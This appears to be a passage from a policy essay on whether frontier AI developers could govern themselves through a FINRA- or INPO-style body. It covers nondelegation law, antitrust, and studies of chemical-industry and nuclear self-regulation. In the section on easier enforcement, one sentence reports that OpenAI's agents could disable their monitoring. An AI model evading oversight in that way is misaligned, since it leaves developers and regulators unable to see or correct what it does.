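In *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader Regulatory Framework*, Steele (2026), a former Treasury official, similarly draws on finance to argue that a self-regulatory organisation can play a narrow role within a system of public regulation but cannot replace it. FINRA enforces securities laws that Congress passed, as well as its own rules. Congress has passed no comparable law for frontier AI, so an AI body would at first have only its own rules to enforce.

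### Public power in private hands

The US Constitution limits how far Congress can let private organisations govern others. Under the private nondelegation doctrine, a private body may help a public agency regulate, but the agency must keep control. Courts disagree about how much control is enough.

In 2020, Congress let a private authority write national safety and anti-doping rules for horse racing, while the FTC could do little more than approve or reject them. A federal appeals court in New Orleans held this unconstitutional in 2022. Congress then gave the FTC the power to change the rules itself, and another appeals court upheld the amended law in 2023. A private body that writes rules for AI would therefore be legally safest if the government agency supervising it could rewrite those rules as well as veto them.

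Sanctions raise the same issue. FINRA used a fast-track procedure to try to expel Alpine Securities, a brokerage that had begun charging customers $5,000 a month to keep an account. In November 2024, a federal appeals court in Washington ruled that FINRA probably could not expel the firm before the SEC had reviewed the decision. Expulsion would have put Alpine out of business before any public official had looked at the case.

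Suspending a company's main AI model could do similar damage, so an AI body might also have to wait for a government review. If the model were helping people attack hospitals' computers, waiting several weeks would be dangerous. Congress could avoid the delay by letting the supervisor order emergency suspensions itself. Under Thomas's division of labour, the supervisor would already handle most of those cases.

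Government control, however, weakens one of the main arguments for a private body. Thomas says that since the Supreme Court's decision in *Trump v. Slaughter*, the president can remove the leaders of independent agencies at will. He wants a private board, whose members the president could not dismiss, to protect AI rules from changes of government. But the president could still influence the board through a supervisor that can rewrite its rules and overturn its sanctions. To help a friendly company, for example, the president could have the supervisor reject the board's strictest rules.

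Thomas would limit the supervisor's edits to certain subjects, require it to give reasons for them and allow developers and the board to challenge them in court. These limits would make interference slower and more visible but could not prevent it entirely, because the Constitution requires the government to keep final authority. The board would still have some protection that the auditors' regulator lacks, because the SEC chooses that regulator's board members.

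### Antitrust law

Federal antitrust law forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrict trade. If three developers agree to hold back their models for ten weeks of testing, a customer could argue that they have restricted supply, even if they did it for safety. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* warns that courts could treat an agreement to slow development as a restriction of supply, and that existing safe harbours offer only partial protection. For instance, the National Cooperative Research and Production Act can spare a registered joint research venture from triple damages, but it does not authorise competitors to fix their release dates.

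A professional body can also break antitrust law. North Carolina's dental board had eight members, six of them practising dentists. After dentists complained about cheaper competition, the board sent at least 47 letters telling people who were not dentists to stop whitening teeth. In *North Carolina Dental v. FTC* (2015), the Supreme Court ruled that being created by the state did not make the board immune from antitrust law. A regulator controlled by people active in the market it regulates is immune only if the state actively supervises it. The supervisor must review the substance of particular decisions, have the power to veto or change them, and not be a market participant itself.

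The ruling concerns state boards, so it would not directly govern a body that Congress created. A state that set up its own AI body, with a board made up mostly of developers, would have to follow it. The Supreme Court applied similar reasoning to federal self-regulation in *Silver v. New York Stock Exchange* (1963). The exchange had told its members to cut their private telephone connections to a Texas dealer, without giving him a reason or a hearing. The Court let him sue under antitrust law, partly because the SEC had no power to review the exchange's action. Congress later gave the SEC more power over the exchanges.

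Supporters of a FINRA for AI have a good answer to the antitrust objection if Congress passes a law, which could authorise safety rules and require a federal agency to review them, as federal law does for brokers. A voluntary body has much weaker protection. Thomas suggests that, until Congress acts, the president could use the Defense Production Act, which offers an antitrust defence for voluntary agreements that the government sponsors.

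In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked for a narrow antitrust waiver for some safety conversations between competitors. OpenAI's top lobbyist, Chris Lehane, said that OpenAI had already worked with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks and saw no need for a waiver, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* reports that FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson was suspicious of companies that wanted both regulation and an exemption, which he said "sure sounds like moat-digging". Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust division, offered to meet developers with specific concerns.

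The two companies may both be right, because they want to discuss different things. In 2014, the FTC and the Justice Department said that sharing technical information about cyber threats was unlikely to break antitrust law, so developers can probably warn one another about a new way to get past their classifiers. The 2014 statement does not cover agreements about when to release a model or how quickly to improve it. That question was still open in November, when the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked contributors whether agreements to slow new capabilities need special protection.

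Ferguson's worry about moats applies to an official body too. Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the smaller developer Cohere, objected to letting a few companies with common commercial interests write the rules under an antitrust waiver. Thomas answers that frontier models already cost billions of dollars, so the cost of complying with safety rules would keep out few newcomers.

But a rule can exclude competitors without costing much. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), makers of steel electrical conduit packed a standards association's annual meeting with new members to keep plastic conduit out of an influential safety code. A jury awarded a plastic conduit producer $3.8 million, which was tripled under antitrust law, and the Supreme Court upheld the verdict. Large AI developers could do something similar with a reasonable-sounding rule that every company must be able to withdraw a model after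 release. This would ban open-weight models, because nobody can recall a model once other people have copied its weights. Thomas would have the supervisor write the rules for open-weight models, which would keep that decision away from competing developers.

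## How AI developers differ from the professions

The table below compares the main cases on the four conditions of enforceability. The last two rows cover whole industries. Responsible Care is the US chemical industry's own safety and pollution programme, and the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) is a body that US nuclear utilities set up to inspect their plants.

| Case | Who fixes the duty | Who detects a breach | Who can act | Sanction |
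|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework alone | The developer | Staff, watchdogs | Nobody, unless the developer misled someone | Damage to reputation |
| California's SB 53 | The developer | Safety staff, watchdogs | State attorney general | Up to $1 million per violation |
| Negligence law | Courts | Injured people | Injured people | Damages, up to what the company owns |
| White House accord | The signatories | Outside auditors, board committees | Nobody, unless a signatory misled someone | None in the accord |
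| Doctors | Hospitals, medical boards, courts | Colleagues, patients | Hospitals, medical boards, patients | Loss of privileges or licence, damages |
| Lawyers in California | State supreme court | Mostly clients | State Bar, state supreme court | Disbarment |
| Auditors' peer review before 2002 | The profession | A rival firm | The profession's own association | Usually mild criticism |
| Auditors since 2002 | Public board (PCAOB), with SEC approval | The board's inspectors | The board, the SEC | Fines, ban on auditing listed companies |
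| Stockbrokers | FINRA, with SEC approval | Examiners, customers | FINRA, the SEC | Fines, expulsion |
| Responsible Care | Trade association, but companies choose their own targets | The company itself; outside certifiers since 2005 | Trade association | Expulsion, never used by 2000 |
| INPO | INPO and its members | Visiting inspectors | INPO, insurers, federal regulator | Higher premiums, suspension, closure by the regulator |

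The clearest difference between frontier AI developers and the professions is that SB 53 lets developers change their own safety frameworks. Professionals work under duties that they cannot change alone. A surgeon, for example, cannot rewrite the hospital's rules the night before an operation.

Most professions could end a member's career but seldom did, even when they had good evidence of misconduct. Hospitals that hid suspensions risked losing their legal immunity, but by late 2008 none had lost it. The best evidence of improvement comes from auditing, where auditors became more careful once outside inspectors could examine their files.

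### Mittelstadt's comparison with medicine

*Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* (Mittelstadt, 2019) compared AI development with medicine at a time when companies and governments were mostly publishing ethical principles, not safety frameworks. At least 84 initiatives had published such principles, and many had settled on ones similar to those of medical ethics, such as preventing harm and respecting people's autonomy. Mittelstadt argued that these principles influence doctors because medicine has four things that AI development lacked: shared aims, a long professional history, proven methods of putting principles into practice, and legal accountability.

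Doctors share the aim of promoting their patients' health and owe them a fiduciary duty, a legal obligation to put the patient's interests first. Companies such as Google and Meta owe their main fiduciary duty to shareholders. OpenAI's directors now have to put the company's mission first in safety decisions, but the people whom a dangerous model might harm cannot enforce that duty as a patient can enforce a doctor's. Mittelstadt also somewhat overstates how far doctors share their patients' aims, since heart doctors at Redding Medical Center performed unnecessary procedures.

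Doctors have had much longer than frontier AI developers to develop their norms. The American Medical Association wrote its first code in 1847, and doctors have since revised their norms after terrible failures. The Nuremberg Code of 1947, for example, followed Nazi experiments on human beings. Frontier developers have had safety frameworks only since 2023. The Hugging Face breach could have a similar influence on AI, but it has not yet led to an agreed rule on how to isolate a dangerous test.

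The objection about methods is weaker than it was in 2019, when two companies could both endorse "fairness" and mean incompatible things by it. A threshold for help with chemical weapons is much more specific, and hardly anyone disputes that a model should not help a terrorist make nerve gas. But the methods are still unproven, because the tests are often inconclusive. People also disagree about how much risk is acceptable, just as they disagreed about fairness.

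The law has changed the most. Frontier developers now face laws on safety frameworks in several states, EU fines and a lawsuit by California's attorney general. Professional accountability has hardly changed, because engineers still don't need a licence and can keep working even if one of the main computing associations expels them.

Mittelstadt also cites research on whether codes of conduct change behaviour. One study found that the code of the Association for Computing Machinery had little effect on software engineers' decisions. A meta-analysis covering many kinds of workplace found that a code had a discernible effect only where the organisation enforced it and made it part of its culture. These findings are a reason to doubt that publishing a safety framework changes much by itself.

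He suggested licensing developers of high-risk systems first. But he warned that professional ethics can direct attention to unethical individuals and away from the companies and business models that constrain them.

### What makes enforcement harder

Professional bodies learn about much misconduct from the people their members serve. A patient knows who operated, and a client knows which lawyer held the settlement money. But most people a dangerous model might injure are not the developer's customers. Someone poisoned by a criminal who used a chatbot may never learn which chatbot it was, and would have had nothing to complain about before the attack. Mittelstadt writes that developers may never see the effects of their decisions, and cites research linking distance from victims to unethical behaviour.

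AI development resembles auditing more than medicine in this respect, because auditors may never meet the investors who rely on their work. The PCAOB's inspectors look for bad audits without waiting for investors to complain.

AI standards also change unusually fast, as Anthropic's repeated revisions in 2026 showed. If an AI case took as long as hospital peer review often does, the developer might have replaced the test and withdrawn the model in question before the case ended. *Could regulating the creators deliver trustworthy AI?* (Ní Fhaoláin and Hines, 2020) proposes a regulated profession of "AI architects", partly because a profession can amend its code faster than legislators can amend a statute. This would help the rules keep up with the technology, but a profession could weaken its code just as quickly, as developers have often weakened their frameworks.

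Discipline also works better when harms are small and repeated. A surgeon's second malpractice payment can prompt a hospital to check the surgeon's work before many more patients suffer. An AI model might cause a catastrophe without any earlier warning, and the damage could exceed everything the developer owns. Near misses like the July breach can provide some warning, but only if developers have to report them.

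Finally, a state loses little when it revokes a doctor's license. If California shut down OpenAI or Anthropic, it would lose jobs and tax revenue, and businesses throughout the state would lose a product they rely on. The federal government would also worry that a shutdown would help China. Developers know this, so they may not believe a threat to close them.

A smaller sanction can deter more if the state is more likely to impose it. Suppose a ban would cost a developer $10 billion, but the state would impose it in only 1 in 10,000 proven breaches. The ban's expected cost is $1 million. A $10 million fine that the state imposes in 60% of proven breaches has an expected cost of $6 million.

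### What makes enforcement easier

A frontier AI regulator would have only about a dozen companies to watch, so it could keep staff at each one, just as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps resident inspectors at nuclear sites.

AI developers' work also leaves detailed electronic records. Hugging Face could examine more than 17,000 actions by OpenAI's agents, while the State Bar of California could not find some of its old files on Thomas Girardi. But the developer controls most of the logs, and OpenAI discovered that its agents could disable monitoring. Logs are also better evidence of what a model did than of who in a large team was at fault.

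Many employees have criticised AI developers in public. In 2018, Google decided not to renew a Pentagon contract after staff protests, which Mittelstadt considered some cause for hope. In 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter asking for a right to warn the public about risks. Skilled AI researchers can usually find another job, which makes speaking out less dangerous for them than for a doctor in a small town. It can still harm them, though. Organisers of a 2018 walkout at Google said the company had retaliated against them, and an employee with valuable shares may keep quiet.

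Competitors can also help with detection. An AI developer can test a rival's model as soon as it goes on sale, whereas a surgeon cannot easily inspect a rival's operations. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to run safety tests on each other's models and published the results. A rival may exaggerate what it finds, as the doctors in Astoria had a motive to do, but other people can repeat the test. Checking is easiest when the framework contains a number, such as xAI's limit on how often a model may lie. Rivals cannot normally test models that a developer uses only internally, such as the research model involved in the July breach.

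### The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme

Because AI developers are companies, the record of industry self-regulation may be a better guide than the professions' record. US chemical manufacturers launched one of the most studied examples, Responsible Care, in 1989, five years after a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990.

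The Chemical Manufacturers Association required all its members to adopt the programme, which contained more than 100 management practices. Like AI developers writing safety frameworks, the companies set many of their own targets. The pollution code, for example, required "ongoing reduction" of waste but did not specify how much. A company could comply by using less paper in its offices. Companies also assessed their own progress each year.

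*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) tested whether the programme reduced pollution. It used data on the toxic emissions that factories must report to the Environmental Protection Agency, covering 3,606 plants and about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. Because some chemicals are far more dangerous than others, the study weighted each one by how small a spill triggers emergency reporting. The threshold is one pound for highly toxic chemicals such as arsenic and 5,000 pounds for isopropyl alcohol, so a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of the alcohol.

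Large plants naturally emit more than small ones, and some products are dirtier to make than others. King and Lenox therefore estimated how much a plant of a given size would normally emit in each part of the industry each year. They then calculated:

**Relative emissions = actual weighted emissions − predicted weighted emissions**

They standardised these differences and averaged them across each company's plants, giving larger plants more weight. A company with a positive score polluted more than expected.

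Members had higher scores than non-members when the programme began, and they improved more slowly afterwards. King and Lenox had warned that poor performers might join to hide behind the industry's good name, a problem called adverse selection. Members might also adopt the programme on paper without doing the work, a form of moral hazard. The association did little to prevent either. One of its board members called its approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and the association had never expelled a member for failing to follow the programme.

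The evidence that the programme made members worse is weaker. When King and Lenox controlled for lasting differences between companies, the gap was no longer statistically significant, though that test could detect an effect only from the few companies that joined or left during the period. The safer conclusion is that the programme did not visibly help. The whole industry's weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the decade, so without a comparison with non-members, the programme could easily have looked successful.

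A later study covering a longer period, *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013), also found a harmful effect. It followed 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001 and, after adjusting for companies' choice of whether to join, estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% relative to comparable plants.

The same economists reached a more favourable conclusion about accidents in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013). They estimated that membership of the programme prevented 2.99 accidents per 100 plants a year, a fall of 69.3%. When they instead matched members' plants with similar plants outside the programme, the estimate was only 0.66 accidents per 100. Both estimates show a benefit, but its size is uncertain.

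One possible reason is that an explosion damages the company's own plant and stops production, while much of the harm from pollution falls on its neighbours. If AI developers respond to similar incentives, they will protect their own systems more reliably than they protect strangers from misuse of their models.

The chemical association made outside certification compulsory from 2005. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) studied 821 plants and found no discernible effect on emissions. *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* examined 1,460 plants and found no significant effect on accidents. These results are a reason to expect less from the auditors promised in the White House accord, since an auditor can confirm that a company has a safety programme even if the programme achieves very little.

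The chemical industry's own recent figures are mixed. The American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2024) reports that members' sulphur oxide emissions had fallen by 45% since 2017, while their emissions of hazardous air pollutants had risen by 2%. The number of plants reporting those pollutants also rose by 14%, and the figures do not compare members with companies outside the programme.

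### INPO and the regulator behind it

King later said in the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that more effective programmes draw on outside pressure, such as the threat of government regulation, and have clear, impartial evaluation. INPO, which nuclear utilities founded after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, has both.

INPO describes its work in the NRC's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2026). It has 22 members and about 375 staff, including employees on loan from the industry. INPO makes a major visit to each plant about every two years. On the largest visits, some 18 to 25 experts examine areas such as maintenance and fire protection and watch operators respond to simulated emergencies. INPO rates each plant from 1 to 5 and reports the result to the utility's chief executive. If the utility does not fix serious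 problems, INPO can take them to its board and eventually suspend its membership.

These powers would be fairly weak on their own. According to the GAO's *NRC's Relationship With the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1991), INPO has no legal authority over the utilities. But the NRC licenses the plants and can fine their owners or order a shutdown. If a utility breaks federal rules and fails to report it, INPO undertakes to make sure the NRC finds out. According to King and Lenox, INPO had twice shared its assessments with the NRC, which in one case ordered a shutdown.

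Insurance gives utilities another reason to cooperate. Their mutual insurer receives INPO's reports, so INPO's ratings affect their premiums. Under the federal Price-Anderson Act, utilities also share the cost if an accident at one plant exceeds that plant's own insurance, so even a careful utility could have to pay for another's accident. Devanney, a blogger who is scathing about the NRC and not a neutral source, argues that this effectively made the utilities one another's insurers and led them to create INPO.

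INPO says that industrial accident rates and radiation doses are near record lows. How much of this is due to INPO is hard to tell, because every US nuclear utility belongs to it and the NRC has regulated them all along. Safety can also save the utilities money. In *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026), INPO executive Jeff Place says that recovering from even a simple emergency shutdown costs about $10 million. An AI developer that delays a release for more tests may see no comparable saving.

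INPO keeps its reports confidential so that staff will speak frankly to its inspectors, but this reduces what the public can learn. The GAO found about 12 occasions in two years when the NRC did not issue a public safety notice because INPO had already warned the industry privately.

An effective industry body can also give the government a reason to reduce its own oversight. In 1982, the NRC cut back one type of inspection because INPO was doing similar work. Camacho reports that in 2026 the NRC's chair, Ho Nieh, cited the industry's strong safety culture to justify plans that included fewer inspections. Yet INPO was struggling to recruit some of the start-ups designing new reactors. Only one of nine companies in a federal pilot programme had joined its scheme for reactor suppliers by April, although several others said they might.

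An AI version of INPO would be affordable. INPO's budget is about $110 million a year, or $5 million per member, which is a little over an hour of OpenAI's revenue. The conditions that make utilities cooperate would be harder to reproduce. King and Lenox note that regulation limited competition between utilities. AI developers, by contrast, compete for the same customers and can gain a great deal by releasing a model first. They also have no shared insurance scheme and need no federal licence that a regulator could suspend.

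The commission that investigated the Deepwater Horizon oil spill considered a body like INPO for offshore drilling. Its co-chairman, Bill Reilly, told reporters that any such body would have to supplement strong federal regulation, according to Claims Journal (2010).
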